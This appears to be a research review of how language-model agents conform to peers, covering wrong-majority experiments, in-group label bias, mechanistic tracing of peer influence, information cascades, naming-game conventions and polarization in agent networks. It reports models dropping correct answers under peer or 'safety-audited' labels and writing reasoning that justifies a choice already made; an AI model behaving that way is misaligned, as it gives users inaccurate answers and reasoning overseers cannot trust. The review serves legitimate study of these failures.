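| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group, model answers at once | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group, model answers at once | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Own group, model reasons first | 8.1% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
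| Other group, model reasons first | 5.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

When the models answered at once, an ally made a clear difference only if its label differed from the majority's. An outsider's right answer backfired, while an ally from the model's own group helped it resist outsiders.

Both results would make sense if the models used the labels to choose between answers. A label shared by all seven participants favours neither answer, but when the ally's label differs from the majority's, a model can favour its own group's answer over a correct one from the other group. The effect was strongest for the meaningless colour labels. A correct green ally raised conformity to a blue majority from 16.4% to 22.5% in models assigned to the blue group, while a correct blue ally lowered conformity to a green majority from 4.2% to 2.2%. When a lone human gave the right answer against six AIs, the models sided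 with the six in 20.0% of trials, compared with 17.4% when the lone dissenter was also an AI.

Claims about safety had a similar effect. Conformity rose to 19.6% when the prompt described the majority as safety-aligned or safety-audited, and fell to 6.2% when it described the majority as lacking that status. The model could not verify either description.

### Reasoning before answering

When the models wrote out their reasoning first, their conformity to an unlabelled majority halved, to 6.7%, and most of the effect of the labels disappeared. The average conformity rates for majorities from the model's own group and from the other group were no longer clearly different from the rate without labels, and an outside ally no longer backfired. The blue and green labels still had a small effect.

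Every majority in this experiment was wrong, so the halved rate can't show whether reasoning makes a model better at judging its peers' answers or only less likely to change its own. Hussain and Nielbo also tested peers who were correct, and found that reasoning improved judgment only on questions whose answers a model can work out.

### Inside the model

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) traced the influence of peers' messages by interfering with the models' computation. They ran each debate among three copies of one small open-weight model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B).

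A language model splits its prompt into short pieces and processes them in a series of layers. A mechanism called attention lets the computation for each piece draw on earlier pieces, and someone with access to the model's internals can cut particular attention connections. Batra and colleagues left the peers' messages in the prompt but cut every connection through which later text could draw on the messages of peers who disagreed. The model could still use the rest of the prompt.

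Just before the agent answered, the researchers compared the probabilities of the peer's answer and the agent's own previous answer. They then measured how much of the peers' influence the cut removed, counting 100% as the effect of replacing the messages with meaningless filler of the same length. The cut removed 132% of the influence in Llama, 117% in Gemma and 80% in Qwen. A figure above 100% means the agent favoured its old answer even more than it did with filler.

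The result for Qwen was incomplete, probably because 24 of its 32 layers use a different mechanism, which carries a running summary of the text forward, and the researchers couldn't cut connections there. As a check, they also hid an equally long stretch of the agent's own earlier response in Qwen and Gemma, which increased the peers' influence. So the change of answer does come from what the peers wrote. The method traces the route of that influence but doesn't explain why the model gives the peers' text so much weight.

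To find out which part of a message matters, Batra and colleagues showed the agents only the peers' answers or only the peers' reasoning. In Qwen, the answers alone multiplied the odds of the peer's answer against the agent's own by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone by about 3.7. The researchers also swapped the labels on two messages, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own earlier response. This raised the odds in favour of the same text by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Kumarappan and Mujoo presented their three wrong arguments as Llama 3.1 8B's own earlier writing, and the model gave up 97.75% of its right answers, more than when the arguments came from named peers.

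Batra and colleagues also made agents answer after reading their peers' messages but before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already gave the new one at this point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed their answer after reconsidering without peers. Llama (52.4% against 35.4%) and Gemma (48.5% against 12.6%) showed the same pattern. Much of the reasoning an agent writes after reading its peers therefore seems to justify a choice the model has already made.

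This is hard to reconcile with Soffer and colleagues' finding that reasoning halves conformity. The results may differ because of what the agents had already written. Soffer and colleagues' models received the question in a new conversation, so reasoning gave them their first chance to work it out in writing. The agents in Batra and colleagues' debates could already see their own earlier response, so writing more may have added little.

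### Does a model want to fit in?

If a wish to be accepted explained most of the yielding in models, removing the group should remove most of the yielding.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested whether models give way even when there is no group to conform to. They used six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After a model had answered a question, they inserted six lines stating the same wrong answer and asked again. When each line was just "The answer is B", with no speaker, the models gave up 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. Attributing each line to a numbered person lowered the rate to 57.4%, while attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4%. The wrong answer in these tests was the model's own second choice, which made a switch more likely, but the models still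 gave up 60.7% of their right answers when the wrong option was chosen at random.

Hu and Qu conclude that most of the effect is informational, meaning that models treat a repeated statement as evidence. In two of the models, the rate fell from 97.0% to 52.0% when the prompt described the same lines as an unrelated random string. That drop fits their interpretation, but a model that was only weighing evidence should have ignored a random string completely. Larger models may resist bare repetition better than these did.

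A habit of pleasing people, learned from human feedback, doesn't explain most of the yielding. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared models from four families with their base versions, which have learned only to continue text. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base version gave up its right answers at least as often. The prompt presented three arguments for the wrong option and ended with "The correct answer is (". The wrong option is a natural continuation of that text, so a model can choose it without having learned to please anyone.

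Models may have learned from human writing to conform more when others can see their answers. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models learned their bias towards their own group in a similar way, from text about people who trust insiders and doubt outsiders. Human writing also contains many people who go along with colleagues in public, especially when a performance review is coming, and a model could reproduce that behaviour without wanting acceptance. This explanation would make it less surprising that GPT-5.1 reacted strongly to a performance review and hardly at all to a named ballot, although people also differ in what makes them conform.

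"Normative influence" is therefore a fair name for a pattern in how models respond, but the evidence doesn't establish a motive behind it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use the term in this limited sense and say they don't claim that a model experiences social pressure. A stronger test would follow one agent from a public vote to a secret one. A person who had gone along only to fit in, rather than because the group had convinced them, would be expected to return to their own view in private. Bito et al. and Bellina et al. compared public and private answers in separate conversations, so their results can't show whether an agent that yields in public would change back.

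## How early choices spread through a group

In most of the experiments so far, scripted peers gave answers that never changed. In a live group, an agent that adopts its peers' answer becomes one more peer for the next agent to follow. A few early choices can then determine the group's outcome, even if each agent is only mildly inclined to follow.

### The cascade model

In 1992, the economists Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published versions of a theory showing that early choices can spread through a group even when people reason perfectly well and have no wish to fit in. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory and presents the simplest case.

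Suppose agents choose in turn between two options, A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each agent has a private piece of evidence that points to the right option 70% of the time. It sees all the earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them.

The first agent follows its evidence and chooses, say, A. The second agent can infer that evidence from this choice. If its own evidence also points to A, it chooses A. If its own evidence points to B, the two pieces cancel out and it chooses at random.

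Now suppose that the second agent also chose A, and that the third agent's evidence points to B. If A is right, the chance of seeing two choices of A is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595. If B is right, it is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. Once the third agent adds its own evidence, the probability that A is right is

(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 0.57

A is still the better choice, so the third agent picks it. It would have picked A with the opposite evidence too, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its choice. The fourth agent and everyone after it face the same decision as the third. From the third agent on, private evidence no longer affects anyone's choice, and the group is in a cascade.

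The first two agents both choose the right option 59.5% of the time and the wrong one 19.5% of the time. In the other 21% of cases they split, and the next two agents start afresh. About 25% of cascades are therefore wrong (0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195)). If seven such agents voted on their own evidence without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong only about 13% of the time. With 21 agents, the vote's error rate would fall below 3%, but the cascade's would stay at about 25% because the later agents' choices don't reveal their own evidence.

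If agents could also see one another's evidence, they would eventually settle on the right option. Group debate therefore has some protection against the spread of early mistakes, since agents usually share their reasoning and write down a first answer before they see anyone else's.

In theory, cascades are also fragile. An agent with contrary evidence should be only 57% sure of A even after a hundred identical choices, because only the first two carried information. A little new public evidence would change its mind. But an agent that mistook ten identical choices for ten independent pieces of evidence would be more than 99.9% sure. Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents seemed to rely mostly on how many peers gave each answer, so a cascade among agents like these could be much harder to break than the theory predicts.

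### Music Lab with language models

The best-known study of cascades in human taste is Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Participants visited separate online markets that offered the same 48 unfamiliar songs. In each of two experiments, eight markets showed how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and a ninth did not. Download counts started from zero in every market, so a song that owed its success to early luck in one would probably do worse in the others. Showing the counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, especially when the site listed the songs in order of popularity.

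Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 13 models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. The other eight were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next 80B. The researchers generated 48 new songs, so that none could have been in the models' training data, and presented only their titles and lyrics.

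Each agent received a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every model had 17 worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any recommendation counts. In eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, the agents saw how many recommendations each song had received, with the titles in random order. In eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size, the agents also saw the counts, but the most recommended songs came first in the list. The whole experiment used 168,480 agents.

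Hashemi and colleagues measured two things. The first is how far the recommendations in a world moved away from those that the same model made independently. Write *p_w(i)* for song *i*'s share of all the recommendations in world *w*, and *p_ind(i)* for its share in the independent world. The divergence, summed over the 48 songs, is

*D* = Σ *p_w(i)* × log[*p_w(i)* / *p_ind(i)*]

It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart. (The researchers add half a recommendation to every song's count, so that no share is zero.)

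The second measure, unpredictability, is how much the worlds differ from one another. Eight worlds form 28 pairs. For each song, the researchers took the difference between its shares in the two worlds of each pair, ignoring the sign, and then averaged over all pairs and songs:

*U* = (1/48) Σ over songs (1/28) Σ over pairs |*p_j(i)* − *p_k(i)*|

Under strong influence, *U* averaged 0.0239 across the 13 models, so a song's share typically differed by about 2.4 percentage points between two worlds, more than the average song's share of 2.1%. When the researchers split the independent worlds into random halves, the difference was 0.28 points. Every model diverged from its independent choices under both kinds of influence.

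The models' mean divergence was also about nine times that of the Music Lab participants under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that don't reason before answering were more than twice as unpredictable as people, and reasoning models were only slightly more so. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were a little more predictable than people.

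Hashemi and colleagues call the human figures a qualitative benchmark because the two experiments differ in many ways. People listened to songs by real bands, sampled as many as they liked and downloaded their favourites, while agents had to pick exactly four sets of lyrics. People also preferred songs near the top of a list regardless of the counts, but most models did not. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since all 13 did the same task.

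The table shows how strongly a song's popularity correlated with its share in the independent world and with its share among the first 30 agents (or people) in the same world. The second column of each pair covers only the choices made after the first 30.

| Population | Weak influence: independent share | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: independent share | Strong influence: first 30 |
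|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Copies of one model have similar tastes and would partly agree anyway, so a high correlation with the first 30 agents' choices doesn't by itself prove influence. But if shared taste were the whole explanation, choices in the independent world would predict popularity at least as well. In Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, the correlation with later shares under strong influence was 0.998 for the first 30 agents and only 0.118 for the independent world.

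To see whether cascades correct themselves, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared the song rankings in each with the independent ranking. People moved back towards their independent tastes in 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds. Under strong influence, their correlation with the independent ranking rose from 0.575 to 0.660. Among the models, the change under strong influence went in both directions and averaged close to zero. This matters more for Gemma 3 4B than for GPT-5, whose agents had stayed fairly close to their independent choices. Hashemi and colleagues note that correction might occur in longer sequences.

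More capable models followed the counts less. Scores on a general capability index correlated with divergence at −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. The reasoning models also scored much higher on average (32.0 versus 11.4), so it isn't possible to tell from these 13 models whether reasoning or general capability makes the difference.

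Average divergence also fell, from 1.19 to 0.75, when agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four. This is consistent with agents relying on the counts when they have little other information, although a larger selection by itself also spreads the recommendations over more songs.

These agents saw only counts, not the reasons anyone had recommended a song, and there was no correct song to choose. The experiment therefore shows how much early choices can influence a group, but not whether discussion would have prevented that influence.

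### Who sees whom

In many systems, agents exchange reasons as well as votes, and each agent hears from only some of the others. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied such groups in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. Seven agents judged whether each of 448 claims was true or false. The fact-checking site Snopes had rated the claims in the first half of 2025. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. In each round, an agent read its neighbours' verdicts, confidence scores and short justifications, then gave its own. Each agent had two neighbours when the group was arranged in a ring, and up to six in other arrangements.

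The agent's verdict was not final, however. The software combined it with the neighbours' verdicts:

*s* = [*αp_i y_i* + (1 − *α*) Σ *p_j y_j*] / [*αp_i* + (1 − *α*) Σ *p_j*]

Here *y* is 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", *p* is the stated confidence, *i* is the agent, and the sums run over its neighbours *j*. The agent's new verdict is "false" if *s* is at least 0.5. The experimenters set *α*, the weight on the agent's own verdict, between 0 and 1. If *α* is 0.75 and all confidences are equal, two opposing neighbours have a total weight of 0.5 against the agent's 0.75, so they can't overrule it, but four have a total weight of 1.0 and can. The software itself therefore produces part of the conformity in this experiment.

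Denser networks reached agreement sooner. With *α* at 0.75, GPT-4o groups needed an average of 5.1 rounds when each agent had two neighbours and 3.4 when it had six. Their accuracy rose from 79% to 85%, compared with 70% for a single GPT-4o agent. Han and colleagues report only that standard errors were below nine percentage points, so the gain from extra neighbours could be due to chance. The denser networks also produced more wrong verdicts held with high confidence.

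In every network Han and colleagues tested, groups agreed faster with a higher self-weight (*α*), although the paper says that a lower one can speed up agreement. GPT-4o groups in which everyone saw everyone took 5.8 rounds to agree at *α* = 0 and 2.9 at *α* = 1. This is probably because an agent reads its neighbours' reports before it states a verdict. At *α* = 1 the formula leaves that verdict unchanged, including any conformity to the reports. At *α* = 0 the software replaces the agent's verdict with its neighbours', so two agents that disagree may swap positions.

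One group settled on a wrong answer even though most of its agents started with the right one. The claim was that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. Four of the seven agents correctly called it false, with confidence scores around 0.6. Three rounds later, all seven called it true, with scores between 0.71 and 0.80. Given the starting verdicts and scores, the formula would not have moved any of the four from "false" to "true" in the first round, whatever the value of *α*. They must have changed their own verdicts after reading their peers' responses. The argument that persuaded them was that spiders head for the nearest cover, which may be a person. The 1992 model doesn't allow for a minority persuading the majority with a plausible story, because its agents can't give reasons.

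Han and colleagues also tested groups in which six agents reported to a central one, which then decided alone. Accuracy depended mainly on the central agent's model. It was 82% with GPT-4o in the centre and GPT-3.5 among the agents reporting to it, and 77% with the two models swapped. The central agent also agreed more often with agents built on its own model (87% against 74% when GPT-4o was in the centre). Han and colleagues suggest that the central agent prefers reasoning that resembles its own, but copies of one model would agree more often even if they never read one another's reports.

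The number of contacts an agent has affects its choices even when the proportion who agree stays the same. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) placed 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, in simulated social networks. They prompted each agent to maximise engagement, showed it a political post and told it how many of the accounts it followed had supported the post. When 2 out of 10 had, the agent shared the post at most 1% of the time. When 20 out of 100 had, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Well-connected agents are therefore more likely to share a post at the same level of support, and the same post spreads differently depending on how the network is connected.

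The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent passed it on 82% of the time. Under the same condition, agents passed on each of the other three posts no more than 23% of the time. In a sparse network, where agents had two contacts on average, the experimenters planted the gun post with 1.6% of the population, and it reached about 73%. The other posts spread gradually in this network, in proportion to how many agents started with them.

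### Shared conventions

Following others is sometimes sensible, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road as everyone else. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether agents can reach such a convention without anyone organising it. They used a naming game in which two agents, drawn at random from a population of 24, each pick a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, but the prompt doesn't mention the wider population.

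Populations of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents each settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, while populations of the older Llama 2 70B took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. Agents almost always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, so any letter with a small lead gained more matches and spread.

Some letters won far more often than others, even when the model had shown no preference for them. In a version with only the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a preference. By its third encounter, the figure was 56.3%. The difference came from how the model used its memory, so testing the model alone with an empty memory would not have revealed it. An agent that had failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while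 an agent that had failed in the opposite order went back to Q only 45.1% of the time.

Ashery and colleagues then let a population settle on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention varied widely. In Llama 3 70B populations, 2% was enough to overturn the weaker letter, while one Llama 2 convention lasted until these agents made up 67% of the population. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter even without them.

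### What changes as the group grows

Largely the same team returned to the game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026). To test populations of thousands without the expense of running them live, they recorded how likely each model was to pick each of two words after every possible history of up to five encounters (1,365 histories). They then simulated agents that drew their words from those probabilities. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B (a Qwen model). Running the models directly gave very similar results.

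GPT-4o agents that had to settle on either "White" or "African" had no initial preference. Groups of three settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, groups of ten 72.0%, groups of 100 98.1%, and groups of 1,000 every time. In other cases, interaction reversed an initial preference. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama groups never agreed.

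Early choices matter less as these populations grow. In a small group, a word can win because a few chance matches early on soon fill the agents' memories with it. In a larger group, such accidents average out, and the result depends on a slight but consistent tendency in how the model responds to its history.

Hashemi and colleagues found that early choices still mattered greatly among 720 agents. The two results probably differ because the agents had different information. In the song experiment, every agent saw the same running total, which the first few agents had started. In the naming game, each agent saw only its last five encounters, so no single early choice reached everyone.

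Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their words. Larger groups were again more predictable. However, they could test fewer group sizes and did not establish whether preferences also reverse in this version.

### Groups that settle against their own leaning

Agents also move towards the majority opinion when nobody rewards them for agreeing. Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia studied this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024). Each agent began with one of two arbitrary opinions, saw a list of everyone else's and chose again, with no instruction to agree. Dolan (2026) describes the results in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents reached full agreement every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. Most models followed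 the majority less as groups grew, but the strongest still reached agreement in groups of more than a thousand.

In a follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) replaced the arbitrary options with 100 pairs of real opinions, such as gun control and gun rights, and tested nine models. They found that one formula described nearly all of the agents' choices:

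*P* = ½ × {1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}

*P* is the probability that an agent chooses opinion A. *m* is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 (everyone supports B) to 1 (everyone supports A). *β* measures how strongly the majority influences the agent, and *h* measures the model's own leaning. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

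Suppose that *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. When the group is evenly divided, an agent chooses A 69% of the time, so the group moves towards A. But if nearly everyone starts with B, the majority's pull outweighs the leaning, and the group stays with about 94% of its members supporting B. Such a trap exists whenever *β* is greater than 1 and the leaning, ignoring its sign, is smaller than

√(1 − 1/*β*) − artanh(√(1 − 1/*β*)) / *β*

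which comes to about 0.27 for *β* = 2. When De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of agents on the side that the model leaned against, this limit correctly separated the opinion pairs on which groups stayed there from those on which they returned.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% did for GPT-5 mini. Gemma agents that started evenly split, for instance, always came to support gender self-identification over biological sex classification. When 45 of the 50 agents started in favor of biological sex classification, nearly every group kept that view. Adding 35 agents that never changed their minds could also shift a group to a new opinion, which it kept after they had left. On the choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

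De Marzo and colleagues call these outcomes "misaligned", meaning only that the group ends up opposed to its own usual leaning, which can be on something as minor as tea versus coffee. The set-up also gives agents very little reason to resist the opinions of others. Each agent has no memory, sees no arguments and isn't told what it chose before, so its prompt contains almost nothing except the list of other agents' opinions.

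That may also explain why two findings about capability seem to conflict. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models generally followed the majority more closely, whereas Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models were less influenced by the counts. A model that is better at using its prompt will track a list of opinions more accurately when the prompt contains nothing else, and will rely more on the lyrics when the prompt includes them.

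## Whether discussion makes groups more extreme

Agents that influence one another may end up with more extreme opinions than they started with. A group that mildly favours a proposal may come to favour it strongly (group polarization), or it may split into two camps that move apart (bipolarization). Researchers often call both changes "polarization", although they are very different.

### Two kinds of polarization

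Suppose four members rate a proposal from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour), before and after a discussion. The table gives an example of each kind of polarization.

| | Ratings before | Ratings after | Mean | Highest minus lowest | Mean distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group polarization | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1.5 → 2.5 | 3 → 1 | 1.5 → 2.5 |
| Bipolarization | −1, 0, 0, 1 | −3, −2, 2, 3 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 6 | 0.5 → 2.5 |

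The first group agrees more after its discussion, and the second agrees less. But the mean distance from neutral, which some simulations use to measure polarization, rises to 2.5 in both. Simple averaging produces neither change. If the members of the first group all moved towards the group's mean, they would end up close together at about 1.5.

### The human finding and its two explanations

The social psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni demonstrated group polarization in 1969. Participants rated their opinions alone, discussed them until the group agreed on a position, and then rated them alone again. Discussion moved opinions further in the direction the group had favoured at the start.

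One classic explanation for why discussion makes groups more extreme is persuasive arguments. If most members lean towards a proposal, most of the arguments they know support it, but each member knows only some of them. Discussion then exposes them to new arguments, mainly for the side they already favoured. The other explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves as holding the admired view at least as firmly as their peers do, so they move further when they find that others are just as firm. Experimenters can separate the two by showing participants only the other members' arguments or only their ratings.

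The first explanation should apply less to a uniform group. Copies of one model can produce much the same arguments, so discussion among them adds fewer new ones.

### Agents that discuss until they agree

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested group polarization in simulated discussions. Four agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, discussed a question until they agreed, and then gave individual ratings. The researchers ran 24 combinations of model and prompt wording, using three models.

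On average, the mean rating moved 0.09 points towards neutral. The standard deviation of the shift across configurations was 0.56, so the average is indistinguishable from zero. In 21 of the 24 runs, the group's final mean was between 1 and 2, which suggests that the agents mostly compromised.

Liu and colleagues then repeated each run with one of five extra sentences in every agent's profile. Only the sentence about conformity, which described the agent as reluctant to hold the group up, had a clear effect, lowering the shift by 0.23 points. A sentence that made agents more open to arguments they had not heard before raised the shift by 0.19 points, but this could be chance. An instruction to say what they really thought increased the number of speaking turns from 2.5 to 6.2 per discussion, but the ratings still ended up near the middle.

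The original discussions had four agents and only 2.5 turns, so at least one agent usually said nothing and persuasive arguments had little chance to work. The longer discussions weaken this objection but don't remove it. The experimenters also assigned the starting ratings, so an agent given a rating of 3 may have no particular reasons for it.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes discussions that "tended to consolidate and strengthen initial leanings". GPT-4o agents, with personas based on survey answers, re-enacted a human experiment on foreign-policy decisions. In one group, five advisers chose between a policy certain to save 200 lives and one with a one-third chance of saving 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Four initially preferred the certain option and one preferred the gamble. Over seven rounds the four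 grew impatient to finalize their choice, but all five kept their original preferences.

Here the agents' tone hardened more than their opinions shifted, and the prompt encouraged this by telling them to stay in character. Several agents justified their choices by citing their persona's attitude to risk. The finding is also based on selected transcripts.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues compared simulated and human groups numerically only on how much members disagreed at the end. On the question about saving lives, simulated groups without a leader disagreed more than matched human groups (an average variance of 0.203 against 0.130, on a scale from 0 to 1). On the other two questions, they disagreed less. One of these asked whether a foreign power had acted with hostile intent, and in the transcript the researchers describe, all five advisers urged caution from the first round. The human figures may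 understate private disagreement, because people who thought their group was unanimous reported the group's decision instead of their own.

### Winning over a neutral agent

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 2,600 debates on five political questions, such as basic income and the death penalty. Some agents argued for a proposal and others against it. After each of three turns, a neutral GPT-4o agent chose the more persuasive side. The debaters came from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families. When two models from the same family faced each other, as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo did, the researchers treated the larger one as stronger.

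The table gives the share of turns in which the neutral agent sided with the proponents. The first two rows are for the larger models.

| Proponents | Opponents | Turns won by proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Two | One, equally strong | 63.5% |
| One | Two, equally strong | 39.4% |
| One | One, weaker | 74.3% |
| One | One, stronger | 39.8% |
| One | Two, weaker | 66.3% |
| Two | One, stronger | 42.2% |

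Debaters were more likely to win over the neutral agent when they were in the majority, but having a stronger model helped more, and one strong debater usually beat two weak ones. Choi and colleagues call this conformity. However, each debater could speak three times per turn, so the larger side also presented more arguments. The neutral agent had to pick a side every time, which makes it more like the judge in an oversight debate than a member of a group. Its choices don't show whether its opinion became more extreme.

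Choi and colleagues report one example of what they call group polarization. Eight agents argued, against a single opponent, that schools should reduce elite education. The first speaker wanted to balance elite and public schooling, and a later one called for abolishing elite education. But these statements came from different agents, all instructed to argue for that side. The example shows that the statements became more extreme, but it includes no measure of what each agent favoured before and after the discussion.

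### How far an agent moves towards a neighbour

Knowing how each agent reacts to a single peer helps predict whether a group will converge or split. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) measures this reaction as a "coupling gain". An agent has an opinion between 0 and 100 and sees the opinion of one neighbour. The experimenter changes only the neighbour's number, records the agent's new opinion each time, and fits a straight line to the results. The slope is the gain, which is 0 if the agent ignores its neighbour and 1 if it copies the neighbour's opinion.

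The gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so when the neighbour's opinion rose by 10 points, the DeepSeek agent's rose by 4.3. The gain was 0.28 for Qwen3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. In the two models for which Yang gives figures, a number attributed to no one had nearly the same effect. This fits Hu and Qu's finding that models yield to a repeated answer even when it has no speaker.

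An agent could also move away from its neighbour, becoming more opposed to a view after meeting someone who holds it. Psychologists call this a backfire effect. If agents reacted like this to the other side, two camps would drive each other apart. In Yang's model, each round multiplies the gap between the camps' average opinions by

1 + 2*γβs*

Here *γ* is the gain and *s* is the share of an agent's neighbours that belong to the other camp. The term *β* is negative if agents move towards the other camp and positive if they move away. Suppose *γ* is 0.3, *s* is 0.5 and the camps start 40 points apart. After one round, the gap shrinks to 34 points if *β* is −0.5, grows to 46 if *β* is 0.5, and stays the same if *β* is 0.

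Yang paired agents that had strong opinions with hostile neighbours. In all five models, the agent either moved towards the neighbour or stayed where it was, so *β* was never positive. In networks that started with one low camp and one high camp, the gap shrank to 38% to 55% of its original size. When the prompt gave agents a confirmation bias (a tendency to favour information that supports their views), the gap stayed at 102% to 109%. Yang concludes that agents don't split into camps unless something in the set-up makes them, and even the confirmation-bias prompt mostly preserved an existing division.

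Agents can also stay divided without such a prompt. In another experiment, groups of six exchanged written arguments instead of numbers. The Claude groups ended with an average spread of 3.0 points and the GPT groups with 4.6, but the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups were still 59 to 76 points apart. DeepSeek had the highest gain when it saw one neighbour's number, yet it barely moved in response to a group's written arguments. An agent's reaction to one number is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves in a discussion.

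### Telling real agreement from a shared bias

When a group of agents converges, its members may have influenced one another, or the model may simply have pulled them all towards its own preferred answer. Yang separates the two by changing where the groups start. If *m₀* is a group's average opinion at the start and *p* is the answer the model prefers, the final average is

*m* = (1 − *κ*)*m₀* + *κp*

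where *κ* is the strength of the model's pull. Take a model that prefers 10, and two groups that start at averages of 30 and 70. If *κ* is 0, the groups finish at 30 and 70, so their starting opinions decided the result. If *κ* is 1, both finish at 10, and the discussion made no difference to where they ended up. Plotting final averages against starting averages gives a slope of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

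On debatable subjects such as remote work and nuclear power, the slope was about 1 in all four models given this test. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups finished about 46 points below their starting average, DeepSeek groups finished 18 points below, and Gemini groups hardly moved.

An opinion can't fall below 0, which might have distorted the flat-Earth results, so Yang also used facts with answers in the middle of the scale, such as that water covers about 71% of the Earth's surface. Qwen groups ended near 71 whether they started at 15 or 90, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting average. A group can therefore reach "real" consensus in this sense and be wrong, or be correct because of a shared bias.

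The same test can reveal group polarization, although Yang doesn't use it for that. If groups that started at 40 finished at 30 and groups that started at 60 finished at 70, the slope would be 2. The slopes of about 1 on debatable subjects are therefore evidence against group polarization in these models. But the agents exchanged ratings, so we can infer little from this about the effect of persuasive arguments.

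### Simulations that split into camps

Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, did find that agents split into camps. They published a revised version in October 2026 as *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*. The main simulations had 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents, each holding one of five positions from left to right. At the start, 40% of the agents were neutral, and each side had 20% with moderate views and 10% with strong views.

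In each round, an agent wrote a short post supporting its position, decided whether to keep talking to its contacts, sent messages to persuade them, and then chose its position again after reading theirs. The share of neutral agents fell to 22.5% when the issue was support for a political party, 5.1% when it was an abortion ban, and 0.4% when it was gun control. The other agents formed a left camp and a right camp. Camps also formed with GPT-4o, ChatGLM, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

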